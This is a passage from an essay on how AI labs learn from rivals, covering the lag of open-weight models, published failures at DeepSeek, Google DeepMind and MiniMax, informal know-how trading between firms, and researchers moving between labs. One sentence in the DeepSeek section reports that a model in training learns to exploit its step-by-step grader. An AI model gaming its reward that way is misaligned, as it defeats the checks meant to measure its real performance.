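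Announcement dates can also make a follower look slower than it was. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, in the last two months of 2020 but did not announce it until December 2021.

### How far behind are followers now?

Most current estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use but not download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined set of tests and looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By the same method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

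How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on what the tests measure. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for cybersecurity in October. But the American government's CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, lagged less on cybersecurity, where it matched a closed model from February 2026, than overall, where it matched only one from December 2025.

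*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the test questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were private. A lab can tune its models to tests it can see, so the public benchmarks probably understate the lag.

These figures all measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Those 93 days are not a forecast of how long Moonshot will take to reach 368, the score of Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in December.

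The lag between two launches doesn't show how much the follower learned from the leader. Suppose Birch launches its product four months after Alder. Birch may have started work on the day of Alder's launch because of the news, or it may have been working for a year and would have launched when it did without the news.

A short lag can mean that the follower started before the leader's release. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Fable 5.1 first reached the same score. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for a new training run. If Moonshot's run took about that long, it began before Fable 5.1 came out, although a lab can improve an existing model in less time. Raschka notes that labs may reach these scores earlier with private models, so the leader's real head start may be longer than the public lag.

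A leader can try to extend its head start by announcing a model without releasing it widely. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, so rivals knew such a model was possible but had little chance to train on its output. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had a similar ability about five months later. Z.ai may have been responding to Mythos Preview or following the general trend. Anthropic says it expected the ability to spread to many models because AI was improving quickly. The defenders used their early access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

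## Which failures do AI labs publish?

When DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model R1, it included a short passage titled "Unsuccessful Attempts", which names two methods that failed and explains why. Other groups were trying the same two methods at the time. AI companies rarely publish such accounts of failure.

### What DeepSeek dropped

One of the two methods was the process reward model, a second model that grades each step of a solution. Suppose a model attempts a problem in ten steps and goes wrong at the fourth. If training rewards only the final answer, all ten steps count as bad. A process reward model should score the first three steps high and the fourth low, which is much more precise feedback.

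*DeepSeek-R1* reports that process reward models, which grade each step of a model's reasoning, are good at picking the best of several finished answers but brought too little benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra compute. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels cost too much at scale. The model in training also learns to exploit the grader, so the lab has to spend more compute on retraining the grader.

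The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The program searches a tree of possible moves and mostly explores the branches that have looked best so far. A value model estimates how good each position is, so the program doesn't have to play every game to the end.

DeepSeek tried to improve its model's maths with a method that had worked for Go. It prompted the model to split answers into marked steps, searched through possible next steps with the help of a value model, and then trained both models on the answers the search had found. Repeating this was meant to improve both models. But a language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of around 100,000, while a chess player chooses among a few dozen legal moves. DeepSeek capped the number of branches at each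 point, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guides every step, its mistakes spoil the answers that both models learn from.

DeepSeek warned that its failures don't prove these methods can't work, and *DeepSearch* (2025) later reported gains from tree search during training. In its passage on the failures, DeepSeek doesn't say how large the tests were, how many versions it tried or how far they fell short, so a reader can't tell whether these are sound null results or ambiguous ones in Lee's classification.

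Another failure, which DeepSeek listed under "Key Findings", may be more useful to rivals. DeepSeek first tried the method that eventually produced R1 on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their scores on the AIME maths exam didn't meaningfully improve. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. Scores improved only in models with 32 billion parameters or more. A lab that tested the idea on a small model, as labs usually do, could easily have rejected it.

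Size was not the whole explanation, though. Elsewhere in the paper, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model that already specialised in mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version.

### Failures at Google DeepMind and MiniMax

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, one of the field's most popular tools. Activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a text, are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry stands for an idea a person would recognise.

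Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the raw activations, did better and takes little compute. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It published the results as an informal post because it did not consider them a good fit for a paper.

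In the post's discussion, a team member explained that this test was only one reason for the decision, since several other practical uses had also failed and the few successes seemed contrived. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, was glad that the team had run the experiments but disagreed with its interpretation. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not make a better detector than an ordinary probe, so the test was weak evidence about autoencoders in particular. A rival lab that heard only that DeepMind had given up on the tool would have missed this dispute.

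Other negative results appeared at about the same time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders looked promising in several settings until they compared them with simple alternatives, which did about as well. They also remarked on how few negative results there were. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that they had wanted the tool to win and only later came to see a rigorous negative result as a contribution. The two teams shared some members, so their findings were not fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later study, mentions a growing number of negative results and adds another. In an artificial test where the researchers knew the right answer, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

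MiniMax published a failure that bears more directly on what models cost. In a Transformer with full attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. More efficient designs skip most of these comparisons. Sliding-window attention, for example, compares each token only with those in a fixed stretch of recent text. MiniMax had combined efficient and full attention in earlier models, but M2, released in October 2025, used full attention throughout.

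Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, wrote *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* because people kept asking that question. Small hybrid models had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which the answer depends on connecting several facts. The team devised a quick test for this weakness and adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. The team had not run the experiments needed to know whether the quick test would still predict performance in larger models.

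MiniMax revealed a second failure by accident. It had left code for sliding-window attention in the public release of M2, and users wondered why the model didn't use it. Sun explained that the team had tried to convert a model to partial sliding-window attention by continuing its training, but the model performed noticeably worse as texts got longer. He thinks a model learns early in training where to look in a long text, and that this hardly changes afterwards.

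Sun's post gives reasons but no scores. MiniMax later described its attention tests in a technical report, which Raschka discusses in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

The post worried at least one competitor, tscholak, who was working on hybrid designs and feared that his team was about to waste compute on a dead end (*Trouble in LA LA Land*, 2025). Within days, people online had concluded that efficient attention was finished, but when he read the post closely, he found that MiniMax had not said that. Sun had written that the company was still working on efficient attention, and the following May VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that the next series would return to a more efficient design.

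### Projects that publish their logs

A few projects routinely publish their failures. When Meta released OPT-175B in 2022, for example, it also released the logbook its engineers kept during training. Over about two months, they restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. Much of the log deals with broken hardware and unstable training, so it is more useful for carrying out a training recipe than for choosing one.

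Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, has its researchers describe each experiment publicly before they run it, and the record stays public whatever the result. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, published *The Smol Training Playbook* in 2025. It explains which changes helped and which did not when the company built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. SmolLM3 is far smaller than a frontier model, so frontier labs can't use a guide like this to learn about failures that appear only at large scale.

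### How much goes unpublished

Nobody outside the labs can count the failures they don't publish. In academic science, however, researchers have estimated how many negative results go unpublished, and Lee collects several of these estimates.

Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which could account for part of the gap.

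Much of the filtering happens before researchers submit anything to a journal. Franco and colleagues followed experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation and found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Creating a place to publish failures has not been enough to change this. The *Journal of Negative Results in Biomedicine* published only around 200 papers in fifteen years before its publisher closed it in 2017, according to *AI needs science's search history* in the investor newsletter Air Street Press.

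Some failures are also published as successes. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing the flow of fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers said their method beat the traditional ones, but 79% of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak traditional method. Such a claim can mislead rivals more than publishing nothing would, because it encourages them to pursue a method that may not work.

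These figures describe academics, who want to publish. Companies have been publishing less about their methods in general. In March 2023 OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Staff also said the company was reluctant to publish work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad next to others. A paper about an idea that had failed in Gemini might face both objections.

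The post on sparse autoencoders came out in the same spring, so the stricter review did not stop every negative result. A finding about interpretability probably gives competitors little commercial help. In 2026, Anthropic extended this caution to what an outside evaluator could publish when it removed material from METR's assessment.

### Why a lab might publish a failure

In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm gains nothing by reporting a dead end, so it keeps quiet. Real labs can benefit, for example by earning credit. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In the same article, a researcher at Ohio State University said that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed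 the paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". The praise was for the whole paper, and the failures were only a small part of it, but they helped make it look candid.

Recruitment is another benefit of publishing failures. Sun's post ends by announcing that MiniMax is hiring and giving an address for applications. An engineer who reads a candid account of a hard problem may want to work on it.

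DeepSeek and MiniMax also release their models' parameters, so they benefit when outsiders build on their work. DeepSeek said it was sharing its findings to help others reproduce R1. Once a lab has published its method, it loses little by also publishing what failed. A lab also loses little by publishing failures on a topic it is moving away from, as Google DeepMind's team was partly doing with sparse autoencoders.

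The published failures also all involve ideas that were already well known, namely process reward models, tree search, sparse autoencoders and efficient attention. Reporting these failures did not reveal a new idea. A lab that invents an idea in private and watches it fail has less reason to publish, since the report would reveal the idea to rivals, who might get it to work.

### Are recorded failures useful?

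Like people, models can learn from failures. Lee cites an experiment in which Toniato and colleagues (2025) added failed chemical reactions to the training of a language model, which then predicted the outcomes of reactions more accurately. Chemists usually attempt a reaction because they have some reason to expect it to work, so a failure shows where a reasonable expectation was wrong.

Failure records can also help AI systems do research. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 31.6% of a set of scientific programming tasks. It solved the same share on a second attempt without any record of the first, and 36.8% when given a short, structured note on what had failed and what to do differently. The percentages fit a set of 38 tasks, so the improvement would be two tasks.

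Wang's other test had an even smaller sample but a larger effect. AI agents built up 58 records, 43 of them about failures, while working on a family of equations for waves. Agents then tried three new problems. They solved none without the records, one with the records of successes and all three with the records of failures. Methods that had worked on one equation often broke down on a related one, and the failure records showed the agents where this would happen.

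*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examines the cost of not having records of failed attempts. In 24,008 attempts by AI agents at a set of AI research tasks, failed attempts accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. The paper then compares two agents on five of the tasks. Both started from the same working solution. One also had a write-up like an ordinary paper, while the other had a record of what earlier agents had tried, including the dead ends.

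The agent with the record made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. On one, it found a good approach after 9 minutes, while the agent without the record took 395 minutes. On another, the agent without the record tried an idea after 19 minutes, saw it fail, forgot about it and tried it again more than five hours later.

But the agent with the record did better on only three of the five tasks. On the other two, it stuck to the recorded strategies, while the other agent found a better one that wasn't in the record. When Liu and colleagues repeated those two tasks with an older, weaker model, the agent with the record did better on both. A list of known failures and suggestions may therefore help a weaker lab more than a strong one, which can come up with better ideas itself.

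A record of a failure also has to include the cause. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long visual puzzles, agents that had reached a dead end tried again with varying amounts of information about their first attempt. None of the 126 retries succeeded, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end. In their notes, the agents blamed details such as a click that had not registered, and never identified the real cause, running out of free spaces. People also leave out possible causes. According to Air Street Press, a review of 234 negative studies in leading medical journals found that only 30% discussed whether the study was large enough to detect an effect.

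Researchers are now trying to recover failures from the records projects leave behind. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reconstruct 13,271 research decisions from saved versions of the code for 599 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The teams behind the papers had abandoned 11.5% of these decisions without a clear replacement and replaced another 12.1%. The true shares are probably higher, because people often don't save code for ideas that fail quickly.

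Gong and colleagues then asked a model to predict a project's next decision from its first few, and scored each prediction from 0 to 4 by how closely it resembled what the researchers did. The model averaged 1.33 both with no help and with lessons drawn from the finished papers of other projects. With lessons drawn from those projects' reconstructed histories, it averaged 1.62. Shuffling the order of the decisions in each history removed most of the gain. The scores measure resemblance to human choices, which may not have been good ones, and the histories include successes as well as failures. Still, the finished papers seem to leave out the information that improved the predictions.

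Code can show that researchers dropped an idea, but rarely why. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) point out that only the researchers know the reasons, and that they remember them imperfectly. Li and Chen therefore relied on the researchers' own accounts to graph the histories of eight projects, with the evidence and reasoning behind each step. In their summary, only DeepSeek-R1 has abandoned branches, which they could draw because DeepSeek had published its reasons for dropping those approaches.

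Labs increasingly record their failed approaches automatically. Anthropic's researchers do much of their work in Claude Code, which logs the whole session, including wrong turns. According to Air Street Press, Anthropic selected 129 moments from these logs when a researcher had gone on a detour, then asked its models what to do next. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, though Anthropic had picked moments where the choice left room for improvement. If such logs help train models to do better AI research, labs have a new reason to record their dead ends carefully and not to publish them.

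## What do researchers at rival labs tell one another?

Labs don't publish most of their failures, but their researchers still go to the same conferences and parties. When an Alder engineer says "We tried adding blocks, and they interfere after a month," the listener learns in a few seconds that the approach failed and can remember it without notes.

Such a remark is also hard to trace. A comment over dinner leaves no record on the company's computers, as copying files might. If Birch then drops its own plan for weekly blocks, nothing in its next model shows why, and Birch might have dropped the plan anyway. The engineer may not think of the remark as a secret, since it concerns something her company no longer wants, though her contract may well forbid her from making it.

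### Can anyone sell a failure?

Knowledge that passes so easily is hard to charge for. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, but by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". Suppose Alder offers to tell Birch, for $1 million, which design to avoid. Birch cannot judge the offer without knowing the design, because it may have been about to spend $10 million on that design or may never have considered it. But once Alder names the design, Birch no longer has a reason to pay.

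Arrow noted that the problem disappears if the seller keeps property rights in the use of the information. For example, the owner of a patented recipe can describe it openly and charge whoever uses it. Charging for knowledge of a failure is much harder, because a firm uses that knowledge by not doing something. Alder could not show that Birch avoided the blocks because of what Alder said.

Birch also has trouble checking Alder's reports of failure. It can test a recipe by following it, but to fully test a claim that an approach doesn't work, it would have to run the experiment it hoped to skip. Birch therefore has to trust Alder, which may be mistaken or may want to steer Birch away from a good idea.

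Arrow suggested that buyers who cannot judge a particular piece of information may rely on the average past value of such information. This is easier for people who deal with each other repeatedly, and engineers in some industries exchange information in a similar way without money.

### Trading know-how between steel mills

Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap instead of starting from ore. He interviewed managers at the four largest firms in the industry, six firms picked at random, and Quanex, which he added because other firms had described it as unusual. Managers at every firm except Quanex said they routinely traded know-how that they regarded as their own property, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms trained competitors' workers for free or sent staff to help competitors set up unfamiliar equipment.

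A typical trade began when an engineer with a problem phoned someone he had met at a professional meeting. That person considered whether the answer was vital to his own firm and whether the caller was likely to help him later. If the answer was useful but not vital, he helped, and the caller owed him a favour. Nobody kept a tally, but the managers expected a fair return. Someone at Bayou Steel told von Hippel, "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows."

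Quanex said it stayed out because it thought it had nothing to learn from the minimills and because it saw itself as competing with makers of specialty steel, among whom it said secrecy was normal.

Minimill engineers sometimes gave away too much. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because it was the only minimill that could roll a particular shape. Then its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the firm's sales department.

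### When does a trade pay?

To explain the trading, von Hippel imagined two firms that each have one piece of know-how the other lacks. He called the profit a firm makes from a piece of know-how when both firms have it *R*, and the extra profit it makes while the other firm doesn't have it Δ*R*. A firm's total profit then depends on what both firms do:

| | The other firm tells | The other firm keeps quiet |
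|---|---|---|
| This firm tells | 2*R* | *R* |
| This firm keeps quiet | 2*R* + Δ*R* | *R* + Δ*R* |

If the firms meet only once, keeping quiet always earns Δ*R* more, whatever the other firm does. Akcigit and Liu give a similar reason for hiding dead ends. But when *R* is larger than Δ*R*, two firms that both tell earn more than two that both keep quiet. Engineers who expect to meet again can make telling worthwhile by refusing to help anyone who only listens. Von Hippel concluded that trading is usually profitable in the long run in this case, and that firms should keep quiet if *R* is smaller than Δ*R*.

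He acknowledged that his evidence for this was anecdotal, but one example fits well. Aerospace engineers told him that they normally shared most know-how freely, stopped when a competition for an important government contract was near, and started again after the government had awarded it. Rivals could usually work out the same know-how themselves, but not in time for the bid, so keeping it secret was worth much more for a while.

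Failures can be worth trading too. Suppose a third lab has launched a product, so Alder and Birch both know that one of ten routes works. Alder has ruled out four of them and Birch a different four. Working alone, each lab needs another 3.5 tests on average. If they compare notes, only two routes remain and each lab needs 1.5. The trade benefits a lab if saving two tests is worth more to it than keeping its failures secret from the other lab. If both labs have ruled out the same four routes, comparing notes saves no tests, and neither lab can know this in advance.

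Frontier labs are usually close to their next release, so they resemble aerospace firms during a bid more than steel mills. By von Hippel's reasoning, their researchers should be willing to discuss failures that any competent lab could find in a week, but should keep quiet about those that took thousands of chips to discover. The failures that spread most freely would therefore save rivals the least time and computing power.

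### Whom do engineers refuse?

Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed technical managers in the American specialty steel and minimill industry by post to test the idea of information trading. Of the 294 managers whose answers he used, 83% had given information to someone at another steel firm in the previous year. Only 2% of those who had received requests for information had never granted one.

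Schrader asked half of the managers about the last request they had granted and the other half about the last one they had refused, which gave him 119 granted requests and 85 refusals to compare. The two groups differed most in whether the manager expected the answer to affect his chances of getting help from the other person later. Managers were also more willing to help people who knew a lot. They were less willing if the firms competed directly, if the information was important to their own firm, or if the other person could not easily get it elsewhere. Friendship made no significant difference to the decision, though it may affect whom people ask.

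Even so, 29.4% of the granted requests came from people at firms that were probably competitors. Schrader had to infer this from the firms' products and customers, because asking directly had put managers off in a trial of the questionnaire. Managers at firms that traded more information also tended to rate their firms as more successful, but the correlation was weak (0.19) and may exist because successful firms are more attractive to trade with.

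In interviews, managers described a rule that someone who learns something from another firm should not pass it on to a third, but may only refer the third firm to the source. The rule protects a recipe reasonably well, since the third firm still has to persuade the source to explain it. It would hardly protect knowledge of a failed approach, because a referral such as "Ask Alder why they gave up on weekly blocks" already reveals the main point, that Alder abandoned the approach.

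Von Hippel's examples are mostly solutions to production problems, and neither he nor Schrader counted failures separately. The two studies therefore show how readily engineers at rival firms talk, but not how often they mention what didn't work.

### Telling everyone, and finding out anyway

Some competitors have gone further and published their results. The economic historian Robert Allen described how iron makers in the Cleveland district of England saved fuel between 1850 and 1875 by building taller furnaces and blowing hotter air into them. Some revealed their furnaces' designs and performance at professional meetings and in print, a practice Allen called "collective invention". Such openness could spread knowledge of failures as well as successes, for example when a new furnace did no better than the last one.

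Allen found it puzzling that firms would help their competitors in this way. Von Hippel suspected that they were really trading, and that they didn't publish valuable know-how until it was no longer secret. But Bessen and Nuvolari later reported that sharing also led to major improvements in steam engines and textile machinery, although most such episodes were short and local.

Firms seldom keep secrets for long. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported, from data on 100 American firms, that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Mansfield treated this as leakage that hurt the innovator. Von Hippel replied that some of it might be trading, in which case the innovator got something back.

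Rivals may take a different amount of time to learn that a firm has dropped a project than to learn that it is pursuing one. Dropping a project leaves fewer signs than pursuing it, which involves ordering equipment, hiring people and talking to suppliers. But staff have less reason to guard an idea they have abandoned. Nobody seems to have measured how long this kind of news takes to spread.

### What people say about AI labs

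Almost all the evidence about what researchers at rival AI labs tell one another is anecdotal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that anyone who wanted the labs' algorithmic secrets could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He was talking about breakthroughs rather than failed approaches, and he had a reason to make the leaks sound bad because he was arguing for much tighter security against the Chinese government. Raschka, interviewed for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *State of AI in 2026* (2026), doubted that any company would have technology that no other company had, mainly because researchers change jobs.

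In *How useful is the information you get* (Buck and Anders, 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to quantify what insiders know. He guessed that a job at a frontier company, with an employee's normal access to private information, would be as useful for learning more as a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. Company staff he had asked gave a similar answer on average, but he was not very sure of it and hoped someone would do a proper survey.

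Shlegeris was estimating how much the information would help him make AI go well, not how much it would help a competitor. He thinks insiders' most important advantage is knowing how companies train models to behave safely. Most dead ends would involve algorithms and model designs, which he considers the least important area for his purpose. He already hears a lot of gossip, so the 2.5 months measures what an employee learns beyond that gossip. A rival lab may take more or less than 2.5 months to hear of a dead end.

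According to Buck and Anders, researchers whom Shlegeris knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. Others occasionally volunteer what seem to be important secrets. Shlegeris often hears about one company from friends at another, and some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors.

Some knowledge doesn't spread through conversation, though. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough to produce huge gains. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method behind its reasoning models. A researcher who makes that mistake in conversation could give away a secret without realising it.

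Some readers of the post replied that hearing a lab's results is less useful than being able to run experiments there and question the people who ran the earlier ones. This matters for failed approaches because someone who hears about the blocks at dinner may not learn which sizes Alder tried. Another reply was that employees who are sure they know the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it. A lab that is sure an idea doesn't work could also wrongly ignore outside research on that idea.

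### Failures in the newspapers

Rival labs all learn of some failures at once because insiders talk to journalists. In November 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic were also falling short of expectations or running late. In December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for its next model and that both had disappointed its researchers. These stories relied heavily on unnamed sources. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

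A competitor would have found it hard to know how to respond to this news, because the disappointing results could have come from a shortage of good training data, a flaw in the design, or a limit to what a larger model can achieve. In Lee's classification, the failure was ambiguous. Rivals learned something more specific in August 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for the training.

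Insiders are still willing to talk to journalists. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes a November 2026 Axios report on disputes over safety inside the two companies, based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. The employees feared that internal models were too powerful to release safely, so the story wasn't about a failed experiment. But people who talk to journalists about a dispute often want to influence it, and someone who opposed a training run from the start may describe its results as worse than they were.

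## What do researchers take with them when they change labs?

If Birch hires the engineer who tested Alder's weekly blocks, it can ask her for details that a remark at a dinner leaves out, such as which block sizes she tried. She can also warn her new colleagues when they propose something she has already seen fail.

Researchers who change labs can bring knowledge of failed approaches without taking any documents. They remember which experiments wasted time. They may know, for example, that a certain kind of gain on small models nearly always disappears on larger ones, and so distrust it when they see it at the new lab. They also have a sense of when to stop a training run that has started badly and when to wait another day.

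The sapphire measurements that Collins studied show how a visitor can teach this kind of judgement. Before a Moscow physicist came to work with them, the Glasgow group would run the experiment several times in a morning, get the same figure and feel tempted to accept it. The visitor, whom Collins calls Chekhov, would make tiny changes for days before he believed such a figure, because matching results could simply mean that the apparatus was losing energy in the same way each time.

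But researchers can misremember their results. Chekhov left the Glasgow group a crystal that he said would give a very high figure. The group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it and never came close. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that he had been wrong about that crystal. A researcher who has moved to a rival company can't go back and check the old lab's records.

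Once someone has learned such a skill, they can pass it on. A member of the Glasgow group who had watched Chekhov work later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

People also lose track of where they learned things. In his laser study, Collins cites a theoretical physicist's remark that six months after hearing an idea, many people have forgotten who suggested it. After a year at Birch, the engineer may believe that a hunch is her own when it came from a result at Alder.

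### Why instructions were not enough to build a laser

Collins identified twelve transfers of knowledge that led to a working model of the Canadian gas laser, which laboratories could not copy from written sources alone. Four involved somebody moving for a long stay, such as a fellowship or a student placement. The others relied on visits and phone calls, and laboratories often had to go back for more information after a first attempt failed.

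One reason was that scientists held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article shows you have done the work but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some hosts answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. A new employee has a reason to volunteer what she knows, but she still owes her old employer confidentiality.

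The other reason was that the hosts did not know which details mattered. In one version of the laser, the electrodes had a curved shape defined by a set of equations. The laboratory that supplied the equations also gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and one British laboratory could not meet that standard. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. Collins thought the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

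On two occasions scientists relied on a go-between who knew the details but had never made such a laser, and neither attempt succeeded. Every laboratory that taught others already had a working laser. By the same logic, a manager who has only read Alder's reports couldn't teach Birch to train the model, but could tell Birch that the blocks failed.

Collins admitted that his example was probably unusually good for making his point. The technique was new, so few of the scientists had learned the necessary skills as students, and much of the know-how was visible in the equipment.

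### Who has moved between AI labs?

OpenAI kept o1's raw reasoning from its rivals, but nine months after the launch Shengjia Zhao, whom Fortune (2025) described as a key researcher on the model, went to work for Meta. Fortune (2025) reported his move in June 2025, along with those of three other OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren. Within a month Zhao was chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group.

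Meta also hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By September 2025, its core team, TBD Lab, had about 50 members, according to Fortune (2025). One of them, Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Even a stay that short could teach someone what a rival was working on.

Some researchers have worked for several competitors in quick succession. Luke Metz left OpenAI to help found Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI early in 2026, and had joined Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Andrew Tulloch, another Thinking Machines co-founder, moved to Meta in October 2025 and was leaving again eleven months later. He had waited until Meta launched its Muse models, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, so he left knowing how the project had turned out.

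Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists more moves from 2026. Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year and reportedly returned to OpenAI. At least half of xAI's twelve founders had left by early 2026, though not all went to rivals.

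No lab publishes how many researchers it gains from or loses to each competitor. The venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks job histories, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one, also in Anthropic's favor. If those engineers took knowledge of failed approaches with them, Anthropic gained far more of it than it lost.

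The largest count of staff moves involves Apple, which is not a frontier lab. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios, though that figure is not limited to AI researchers. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. If so, knowledge can leak in interviews, before anyone changes jobs. xAI has also sued OpenAI over its hiring of xAI staff.

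A new hire's advice is especially valuable where computing power is scarce. In Business Insider's *I work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs and used to be at OpenAI*, a researcher whom NDTV identifies as Prakhar Agarwal says that if a frontier lab hires too many people, each one's share of the compute becomes too small to do anything. Suppose 50 researchers share 10,000 chips equally, so each has 200. A hire who persuades them to cancel a week-long test on 2,000 chips frees as much computing power as ten of her colleagues use in a week.

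Meta's results suggest that such advice is of limited help. Its leaders describe a "complete talent reboot" in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an October interview recorded for the launch of the model of that name. The testing company Artificial Analysis then scored the standard version of the model at 44 on its general index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta had hired from all three leading labs more than a year earlier and was spending on the order of $100 billion. Those hires did not close the gap, though Meta might have been further behind without them.

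### Liang Mong-song's move to Samsung

The chip industry has a better-documented case. Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. He worked on its research into FinFETs, transistors that have a raised, fin-shaped channel and waste less power. In 2006 TSMC passed him over for one of two posts as head of research and put him in charge of a programme to get more out of older technology. He told a court that he had felt "cheated, insulted and completely unappreciated". He left in February 2009.

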